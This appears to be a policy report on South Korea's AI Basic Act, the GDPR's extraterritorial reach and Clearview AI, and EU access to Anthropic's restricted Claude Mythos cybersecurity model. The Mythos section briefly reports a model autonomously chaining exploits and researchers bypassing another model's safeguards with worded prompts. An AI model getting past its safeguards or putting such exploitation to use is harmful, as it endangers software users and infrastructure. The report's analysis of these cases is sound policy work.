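Providers of generative AI must also notify users and label what the AI produces. A machine-readable watermark is enough for most output, but deepfakes need a label that people can clearly recognise. A company that uses generative AI only for internal business is exempt.

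### Very large models

Article 32 contains the safety duties for large models. A model must meet three conditions at once, as Digital Today, a Korean technology publication, reports:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total
- it applies state-of-the-art technology
- it risks affecting people's fundamental rights broadly and seriously

Its provider must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the minister. The decree's threshold counts all the operations used in training. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* both give the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed.

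The compute condition is about the same as in the three American state laws, so the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the hypothetical developer Norvane falls below it. The other two conditions make the Korean rule narrower than the American ones. A developer whose model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP could argue that the model's main dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, are security risks and don't concern fundamental rights. The ministry could answer that a serious attack threatens people's lives, but it would have to win that argument before any duty applied.

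The safety duties may not have applied to any model so far. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model had reached 10^26 FLOP, although the government expected some to do so soon. When the Act took effect in January 2026, the government said that no model anywhere met the criteria, as Jie reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). Since then, the government doesn't appear to have published a count, and developers have released many larger models. Jie calls South Korea the first country to establish such safety requirements. The EU's requirements had applied since August 2025 and California's since 1 January 2026, but neither is a country.

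The Stimson Center points out that a single system can fall under both sets of rules. If a bank's loan software ran on a model that met all three conditions, the model's developer would have to submit a safety report to the ministry, and the software's provider would have to meet the high-impact duties.

### Conduct abroad that affects Korea

Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. This is a version of the effects ground, which the EU's AI Act lacks. In *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a lawyer's column on foreign companies under the Act, 이 (2026) concludes that a company that offers a Korean-language service or earns money from Korean users can't escape the Act by keeping its servers and offices outside Korea.

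A rule based on market access, like the EU's, would also cover most of those companies. The effects clause makes more difference for a company with no Korean customers, but the Act has few duties that such a company could break. Suppose an AI agent that Norvane is testing in country A breaks into a hospital's server in Seoul. The hospital doesn't use any Norvane product, so the ministry would have to argue that the attack affected the Korean market, and then find a duty that Norvane had broken. The notice and labelling rules protect people who receive a service, and the high-impact rules concern AI in the listed fields. That leaves Article 32, which applies only to models that meet all three conditions.

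### The domestic representative

Even where a duty clearly applies, the ministry needs someone in Korea to deal with. Article 36 therefore requires a foreign company with no address or place of business in Korea to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of four criteria, three of which depend on size. Korean telecommunications and data protection laws already used domestic representatives. The dollar figures below come from *South Korea AI Basic Act*, published by the US government's International Trade Administration.

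Ostrel, a hypothetical company in country A, sells a chatbot and has no office in Korea. Its daily Korean users averaged 600,000 in October 2026, 900,000 in November and 1.5 million in December. The average over the quarter is

(31 × 600,000 + 30 × 900,000 + 31 × 1,500,000) ÷ 92 ≈ 1.001 million.

| Criterion | Ostrel in 2026 | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) | $90 million, or about 136 billion won | No |
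| AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) | $90 million worldwide, including $4 million (6 billion won) in Korea | Only if sales outside Korea count |
| One million daily Korean users on average in the last three months of the year | 1.001 million | Yes |
| A past fine for disobeying a ministry order | None | No |

Ostrel must appoint a representative because of its number of users. If the December surge had come a month later, Ostrel would have stayed below the user threshold until the ministry could look at the figures for late 2027.

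The revenue criterion is less clear. Shin & Kim describe it as AI-service revenue without limiting it to Korea, but Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* reports it as domestic sales. If worldwide sales count, even a small foreign AI company with a few Korean customers could need a representative. The IAPP article's complaint that the government set the threshold exceptionally high is stronger if only Korean sales count. Kabar reported in January that OpenAI and Google met the criteria.

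The representative's three tasks are to submit the safety results for very large models, ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and support the company's high-impact safety measures, including by checking that documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while performing these tasks, the breach counts as the company's own. The representative doesn't have to be Korean, but the government's help desk advises that it should be able to communicate well in Korean.

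Ostrel's representative would have very little to do. If the chatbot's model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Ostrel doesn't offer it for any listed use, the representative has no safety results to submit and no high-impact measures to support. Ostrel must notify users and label output, but the representative's tasks don't include these duties. Meanwhile, a foreign company that sells diagnostic software to a few Korean hospitals needs no representative if its revenue is small. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the duty to appoint a representative should depend on risk instead of size, and these two cases support that view.

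The EU's authorised representative has a stronger role than South Korea's, since it must report a provider it suspects of breaking the rules. South Korea continues to extend its representative requirement to other laws. Lee (2026) reports in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* that the Korean competition authority has told large foreign platforms to appoint representatives under consumer law by 21 January 2027.

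### The grace period and the fines

The Act has applied since 22 January 2026, but the ministry promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least a year, except in serious cases. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists the serious cases as deaths, human rights violations and national damage. The Act's duties already bind companies during this grace period, whereas the EU postponed the start of its high-risk duties. A product first sold during Korea's grace period doesn't gain a lasting exemption.

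The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A company that tells users about its high-impact AI but neglects the other high-impact duties, such as risk management and human supervision, can therefore be fined only if it disobeys a corrective order. The decree sets the fine for failing to appoint a representative at 20 million won (about $13,000), however often the company repeats the breach.

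South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a company with a turnover of $10 billion takes in roughly every minute. The EU's ceiling of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover allows a fine of $300 million for the same company, about 15,000 times as much. The Korean maximum is a larger share of revenue for small firms, and would be a tenth of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns 300 million won.

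A small fine can still affect a large foreign company that wants to stay in Korea. Banks and hospitals may not want to buy from a supplier that the ministry has publicly penalised, and a company fined for disobeying an order must also appoint a representative. The International Trade Administration advises American firms to assess compliance before they launch in Korea. Its summary doesn't mention the size of the fine, but it does mention suspension orders, which could cost a company far more than $20,000 to obey.

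At the other extreme, a company with no assets or ambitions in Korea could ignore a fine of any size. The low maximum fine weakens the law most for companies in between, which have valuable Korean business but would have to spend much more than $20,000 to comply. They can treat the fine as a minor expense, especially the fine for not appointing a representative, who may cost more than $13,000 a year. It would be better to set the maximum as a share of Korean revenue, because it would then grow with what the company stands to lose by leaving.

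### The first year

Companies have mostly complained that they don't know what the Act requires. By late September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). In October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). The federation objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as AI for customers.

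In a survey of 101 start-ups presented at the National Assembly in January, only 2% had a compliance plan and were preparing (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). The survey is almost a year old, so it doesn't show how ready start-ups are now. But on 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period, which ends in January 2027. It argued that the transparency standard is unclear and that the ministry still hasn't finalised its detailed rules on high-impact duties. A developer quoted in the federation's report feared having to rebuild systems when those rules change.

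Others worry that the Act protects people too little. Before it took effect, APC (2025) raised concerns about privacy and consent in public welfare systems, including software that looks for benefit fraud. In November 2026 Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the lack of adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts by itself and causes harm (김, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, presented the guidance-first year as a model for other countries (심, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, 2026), but it sells AI services to companies that the Act regulates.

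Members of the National Assembly have proposed both tightening and loosening the Act. They introduced nine bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, which could cover dangerous models that Article 32 misses. Others would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents can do, or expand the high-impact list to include software that assigns work and manages staff. Another would remove the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction. All nine were at an early stage in August.

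The amendments that took effect on 21 July mainly promoted AI. They ask public bodies to consider AI products first and support people who have difficulty using AI (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). In November the government said it would rely on the Basic Act and existing laws where possible, and write separate laws only for gaps such as defence (서울신문, *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비*, 2026).

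The ministry's fullest reply to its critics has come from a study group that met for about eight months, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. According to 박 (2026), in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로*, the group's draft would clarify the terms for developers, service providers and users but keep regulation to a minimum. It would leave AI agents to existing law and guidelines for now, partly because no other jurisdiction has rules specifically for them. The group also reasoned that AI services had caused no particular problems so far, but this is weak evidence because the ministry has spent the year investigating only exceptional cases.

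By 9 December the government hadn't decided whether to extend the grace period. The employers have a fair point about the high-impact duties, since companies can't be sure of meeting rules that the ministry hasn't finished. But companies don't need those rules to tell users that a product runs on AI or to appoint a representative. The ministry could start enforcing these simpler duties in January and give companies more time for the rest.

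## What European data protection law achieved abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018, so it provides much more evidence than the AI Act of how EU rules affect companies based elsewhere. Like the AI Act, it covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU. It also covers companies that monitor people's behaviour there, even if they sell nothing in Europe. Many large companies outside the EU follow the GDPR in all their operations, according to Columbia Business School's *Hey US Tech Here Comes Brussels Effect*. Others apply it only to Europeans, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI has largely ignored it.

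### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, developed the theory of the Brussels effect to explain why companies would apply EU rules where nobody requires them to. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can spread its rules without treaties or other countries' cooperation. A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards, and may then find it cheaper to meet them everywhere than to run two versions of its business. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions, all of which have to hold:

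- The jurisdiction has a consumer market so large that companies can't afford to leave it.
- It has the regulatory capacity to turn that market power into influence, which means institutions that can write detailed rules and enforce them.
- It has the political will to make strict rules.
- It regulates something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can go to a country with lighter rules.
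- Companies can't easily divide their product or conduct by market.

The fifth condition, non-divisibility, explains why a company may follow one EU rule worldwide and another only in Europe. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) calls production non-divisible when separate standards are not "legally or technically feasible, or economically viable". A global merger is legally non-divisible, because two companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe. Data protection is often technically non-divisible, since engineers build privacy settings into a product's design. A company may also choose a single standard to protect its reputation, so that customers elsewhere don't feel less protected than Europeans.

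Bradford describes firms that would prefer a different rule but adjust because losing the market would cost more. The theory implies that the effect can weaken when it becomes cheaper to sell different versions of a product in different markets. In the 2021 interview, Bradford listed geo-blocking (restricting a service by the user's location) among the developments that could weaken it.

### Companies and governments as imitators

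Bradford distinguishes a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules abroad, from a de jure one, in which foreign governments pass similar laws. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one. An exporter that already meets the EU standard has a reason to lobby for it at home, because its domestic competitors would then have the same costs. EU laws are also easy to copy because they are detailed and available in many languages.

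The GDPR also gives other governments an incentive to adopt similar rules. It restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, but the Commission can largely lift the restrictions for a country whose own law gives adequate protection, as it has for Japan and South Korea. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) cites a study that found strong signs of European influence on privacy standards elsewhere, as governments tried to keep access to the European market. ITIF objects that the people affected by these rules had no democratic say in them and that the rules may not suit local conditions.

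The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision, so a government gains little access to the European market by copying it. Copying can also be shallow. South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles the EU's law in structure, but its fines are tiny.

The difference between the two effects matters for safety because a company can drop a voluntary global policy as soon as it becomes expensive, whereas local officials can enforce a rule that the company's home government has adopted.

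### Google and worldwide search results

*Google v CNIL*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in September 2019, concerned a service that the provider could divide by country. Since a 2014 judgment, Europeans have been able to ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, for example because the information is out of date. In 2015 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its European versions, and later offered to hide them from users whose internet address was in the same country as the person who had requested the removal. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000.

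The Court held that EU law didn't require worldwide removal. A search engine must remove the links from its versions for all the member states and, if necessary, take measures that prevent or at least seriously discourage users in the EU from reaching them through a foreign version. If a woman in Lyon has a link to an old newspaper report removed from the results for her name, a neighbour who searches her name on the American version of Google should not find it, but an employer in New York still can.

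The judges reasoned that many countries don't recognise a right to have links removed, and that societies balance privacy against access to information differently. They found no sign that the EU legislature had meant to strike that balance for the rest of the world. But they said the legislature could require worldwide removal, and that a national authority may still order it after weighing the competing rights in a particular case.

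The judgment suggests that the GDPR's global influence depended more on companies' costs than on legal compulsion. Google could separate its European results cheaply, so it did, and the Court accepted this. The Court acknowledged that worldwide removal would have protected the person requesting removal better. But it would also have let a European regulator decide what people in other countries could find, and a country with heavier censorship could make the same demand.

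### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview's software collects images of faces from the public internet and converts each into numbers that describe its features. A client uploads a photograph and receives similar faces from the database, with related information. The clients work in national security and criminal law enforcement, according to the summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images, including many of Europeans who have never heard of it.

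Five regulators have fined the company:

| Country | Fine | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | €20 million | March 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | May 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 |
| France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for disobeying the first decision | October 2022 and May 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continued violations | May 2024, announced in September |

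Excluding the possible additional Dutch amount, the four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million, which matches the figure of nearly €100 million in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The Greek fine was about twice the regulator's previous largest, according to IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI*.

Clearview has refused to comply or pay "except in limited cases", according to Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations*. No regulator appears to have announced that it collected its fine. The company has no base in Europe, so officials have no office to search and no obvious bank account to seize, and American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports that Clearview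 didn't contest the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal.

The GDPR, like the AI Act, requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU. EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists this duty among the legal provisions for the Dutch decision. But a company willing to ignore a €30 million fine can ignore this duty too.

The Dutch regulator therefore looked for people it could reach. It warned Dutch organisations that they could expect heavy fines for using Clearview, and began to investigate whether the company's directors were personally liable. The regulator acknowledged that earlier penalties hadn't changed the company's practices (SiliconANGLE, 2024). In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI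 after regulatory fines fail*. Austrian law allows prison sentences for some data protection offences, which could matter to an executive who wants to travel to Europe.

These measures may have kept Clearview out of the European market, but they don't remove Europeans from its database, so an American police force can still search for the face of someone in Athens.

### The British case

In Britain, Clearview challenged the Information Commissioner's fine and order to delete British residents' data, and the courts are still deciding whether the regulator had the power to fine it. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal sided with Clearview. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal found the company's activities to be within the law's territorial scope but outside its material scope, meaning the kinds of activity the law covers. Clearview's foreign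 clients were doing police and security work, and the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers activities that member states have reserved for themselves, and that a private company doesn't benefit from it just because its clients are foreign governments. It also interpreted monitoring people's behaviour broadly, to include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later use, without anybody watching. Even if only the clients monitor people, the law covers a company whose data processing is related to that monitoring.

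The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the substance, but in December it let Clearview appeal first (ICO, 2025, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour and says that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The privacy charity Privacy International argues that only governments can claim governmental immunity. It adds that the appeal must fail if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

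As of early December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have ruled. If the regulator wins, the First-tier Tribunal will still have to decide whether the fine was justified, and the regulator would then have to collect it from a company with no base in Britain. More than four and a half years have passed since the fine, which is longer than most AI models stay in use.

The GDPR probably reaches further than the AI Act in Clearview's case. The AI Act prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, but its scope article probably doesn't cover Clearview if the company sells nothing in the EU and its clients use the results elsewhere. The GDPR applies because the people in the photographs are in Europe, though it hasn't stopped the company.

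### Applying the conditions to AI models

The first condition largely holds for AI. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and a developer that has already paid to train a model wants to spread the cost over as many customers as possible. But it doesn't hold for developers that don't need European revenue, such as a company that uses its best model only for its own research.

The EU's regulatory capacity is less certain. Data protection authorities had decades of experience before the GDPR, but the AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. It also has to judge whether the providers' tests were good enough. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, points out that evaluation methods are changing faster than formal standards and that there are few qualified outside evaluators.

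EU rules for models are strict by international standards, although some American states go further on internal use and outside audits. Bradford based the theory of the Brussels effect on the older idea of the California effect, in which manufacturers apply California's strict standards to everything they sell in the United States. California may have more influence than the EU over the internal use of frontier models, especially since several leading developers are based there.

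The fourth condition holds for customers but not for development. A hospital in Milan can't move to avoid the AI Act, and a provider that serves the hospital has to comply no matter where it trained its model. But a company can choose where to train, test and use its models before release. *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes, for instance, that it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the Union.

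AI models are hardest to place under the fifth condition, because a company can divide some parts of the product and not others. Norvane, the hypothetical developer from the earlier examples, needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model. With 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a separate European model would take

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 9 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 104 days of computing. Norvane would rather train one model for everybody. But it can block access from European internet addresses, switch off a feature there or add a filter to the European service at far lower cost. Whether a rule spreads therefore depends on which part of the product it changes:

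| What the rule changes | Can Norvane limit the change to Europe? |
| --- | --- |
| Choice of training data | Only by training a second model |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, since the results describe the same model everywhere |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Only for copies in Europe, which would leave the others exposed |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes |
| Labels, notices and individual features | Yes |
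| Reports to the AI Office | Yes |

People outside Europe are therefore more likely to benefit from rules about training, testing and security than from rules about the finished service, although a company may still prefer to offer the same version everywhere for convenience or reputation.

### Predictions from 2022 and what happened since

In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the proposed AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They tentatively concluded that both companies and governments would probably copy parts of it. They thought companies were most likely to do so for high-risk systems sold by large American technology firms. They wrote before ChatGPT was released, when the Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

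Their main prediction about companies hasn't been properly tested, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027. The record on governments is mixed. South Korea followed the EU in part, but Colorado narrowed its law on high-risk systems before it took effect.

For general-purpose AI, companies have repeatedly used the option of treating Europe differently. Several well-known products reached the EU months after the United States:

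| Product | First release in the United States | First release in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta AI, a chatbot | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features |
| Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results | May 2024 | March 2025, in some countries |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 |

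Not every delay was due to regulation, since companies often introduce products country by country. But Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and Meta paused its European plans in June 2024 after the Irish data protection authority objected to its use of Europeans' posts for training. Meta also said that July that it would withhold its next models that handle images, and it later wrote licences that excluded EU companies. The AI Act's duties for model providers didn't apply until August 2025, so they can't have directly caused any of the delays in the table. (Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 was a different matter, because most American customers couldn't use the model either.)

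All four products eventually reached Europe, which supports Bradford's claim that the European market is too valuable to abandon. But while a company withholds a product, Europeans avoid its risks and lose its benefits, and the version sold elsewhere stays the same.

A company can also apply some safeguards worldwide and others only where local law requires them. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok caused a public outcry by making sexualised images of real people. In January 2026, X, the social network that hosts Grok, said it would stop all users worldwide from using the Grok account to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But it blocked the generation of such images only in places where they were illegal.

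Safety frameworks look more like a Brussels effect, because a framework written under the EU's Code of Practice governs how a company tests a model before release and so affects customers everywhere. However, the EU's influence is less clear because some companies had frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California's law now requires a framework too.

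The EU's contribution was probably to make an existing practice harder to abandon, and to add a regulator that receives a report on each model. This has some value because companies can weaken voluntary policies under commercial pressure. But it is difficult to identify a specific safeguard that a company adopted because of the Code and then applied worldwide. If a company writes one framework to satisfy both EU and California law, the framework doesn't show which law mattered more.

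### Complying with the letter of the law

Companies can also reorganise their products so that fewer of the rules apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", a word for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To qualify, the conduct must comply with the letter of the AI Act, defeat its purpose and make economic sense. Companies might try it because, according to estimates the paper cites, compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs.

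The taxonomy has three tiers, which depend on how much of the Act the company escapes.

The most ambitious approach is to stay outside the Act's scope. For example, a company abroad could use AI to label the speech, images and sounds in a video, have a simple rule-based program combine the labels into one, and send only that final label to a search service in the EU. The company could argue that nobody in the Union uses the output of an AI system. This argument seems weak because the final label still depends on the AI's results, but no court has ruled on it.

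The second tier uses the Act's exemptions, such as the one for models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could classify work on a future product as research, knowing that some of the data or models would probably end up in commercial use. The paper compares this with Japan's use of a research exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. A product loses the AI Act's exemption when the company sells it, but the company may not have documented its early decisions about the product's data.

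In the third tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but tries to qualify for a category with lighter duties. For example, a company that makes AI for schools could present its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, and so avoid the duties for a high-risk educational system. That would be difficult if its advertisements showed teachers marking exams with the product, and easier if the company didn't mention educational uses.

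These are mostly predictions. The paper, published in 2025, acknowledges that there was little evidence at the time of companies avoiding the AI Act in these ways, and it relies on analogies from other fields. It recommends that the EU clarify that the Act still covers systems with a person or simple software at the end. It also recommends that independent assessors check companies' classifications, which seems more useful because a company can design around a clearer definition too.

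### Making compliance the cheapest option

Christoph suggests changing the companies' costs instead. If one set of tests and documents satisfied the EU and was useful to regulators elsewhere, a company would save money by using it everywhere. The EU would then influence other countries through evaluations, documentation and incident reports that they find convenient to accept, even if they never copy the AI Act.

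A regulator in Tokyo may not be able to tell from a report written for Brussels how thoroughly a model was tested. Christoph proposes a standard summary that lists the model version, the evaluators' access to it, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards they looked for. Each regulator could then decide whether the results met its own requirements. Evaluators could still use different methods, which matters because one method may find a danger that another misses.

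The proposal fits the fifth condition well. A model is the same in every market, so repeating the tests for each regulator is mostly waste. Christoph expects the approach to work best in countries that import AI. Governments that want their own AI industry may prefer to build up local evaluators, even at higher cost.

Cheaper compliance would help most with companies that already want to sell in Europe and object mainly to the paperwork. It would help less where a rule forbids something profitable. Clearview's product, for example, depends on photographs that European regulators say it had no right to collect, so better paperwork would not make it compliant.

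## Claude Mythos Preview and the European regulator's access to foreign models

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and gave it only to organisations it had selected. Some of the flaws it found were in operating systems and browsers that almost everyone in Europe uses, but no EU institution could test the model until September. The EU spent months negotiating for access, even though it already had a law on powerful models and an office to enforce it.

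### The restricted release

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them.

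In the preceding weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, most of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

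Anthropic gave two reasons for not releasing the model generally. It had no safeguards strong enough to stop people from using the model for attacks, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before other developers caught up. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said the safeguards are difficult to build because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, so a filter that blocks attackers can easily block defenders too.

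Anthropic briefed senior US officials before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had published its own assessment by the following week. The institute found a significant improvement over earlier models but couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

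EU countries knew much less. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe surveyed by Politico, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but hadn't been able to test it. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the future availability of such tools raised questions of national and European sovereignty. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who advised the Commission on its Code of Practice, objected to a private company controlling a model with such far-reaching effects.

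Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states also demanded access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. They argued that European institutions couldn't see what the model had found in software they relied on. They were only partly right. When Anthropic reported a flaw in Linux and the maintainers fixed it, the fix protected European servers as well as American ones. But a European bank couldn't use Mythos to check its own software, and officials couldn't judge how exposed their systems were to flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

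### From the first meetings to ENISA's tests

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the Commission to secure access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on 6 May, but Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee her office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was less worried, saying that companies were already successfully using weaker models to fix their own software.

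George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's talks with governments, wrote to the Commission that month and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, the company's model for security work. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had by then held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question.

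Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May, and Anthropic then offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on terms. One issue, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, was how much access Anthropic could have to EU computer systems when European officials used the model. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme.

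The US government then interrupted access for everyone. Anthropic had just released a successor, Mythos 5, to selected partners, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Researchers showed that carefully worded prompts could get past Fable's safeguards, and the US Department of Commerce responded with an export control directive. Anthropic said the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use the next day, but at first Mythos 5 was available only to approved American organisations.

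Anthropic did attend a second parliamentary hearing, on 14 July, but sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, instead of its head of public policy, whom the committee had invited. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak said afterwards that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe", according to White in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Another Dutch member, Dirk Gotink, was more concerned about Washington, because the June directive suggested that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had assumed.

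On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and more than three months after it offered access. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission didn't say whether political pressure had helped.

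Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA is allowed to use Mythos only for defence and that in September it didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1. In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members to a new programme that includes Mythos 5.1 and later models, so ENISA may now qualify for them. But neither Anthropic nor ENISA appears to have announced that the agency has received one.

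### Whether Mythos was on the EU market

In April, Heise's *Anthropic* described EU authorities as formally powerless, because the AI Act covers only models available on the EU market. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, gave the same explanation to Politico. But the harm Europeans feared could happen without a sale in Europe. Someone in another country could use Mythos to find a flaw in a Frankfurt bank's software and break in.

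The Act's other grounds for covering foreign companies don't help much here. Anthropic's search for flaws would be hard to fit into the Commission's rule on internal use, which requires a link to a product, a service or people's rights in the Union. Microsoft might use Mythos to repair Windows, but the copy of Windows it then sells in Lyon doesn't contain Mythos. A vulnerability report that a programmer in the EU acts on could count as output used in the Union, which would bring the AI system under the Act. But finding bugs isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so hardly any duties would follow.

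The legal position therefore depends largely on whether anyone in the EU had access. No EU institution did before September. Whether any EU companies did is less clear, because Anthropic didn't name the 40 or so organisations it added in April or most of those it added in June. The June group included power, water and healthcare organisations and came from more than 15 countries, so some were probably in the EU.

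If so, Anthropic had probably placed the model on the EU market. The Act sets no minimum number of customers. Free supply can count, but Glasswing members pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once they have used up their free credits. Access for one Spanish electricity company might have been enough to give Anthropic the duties for a systemic-risk model, assuming Mythos is one, as a model this capable almost certainly would be.

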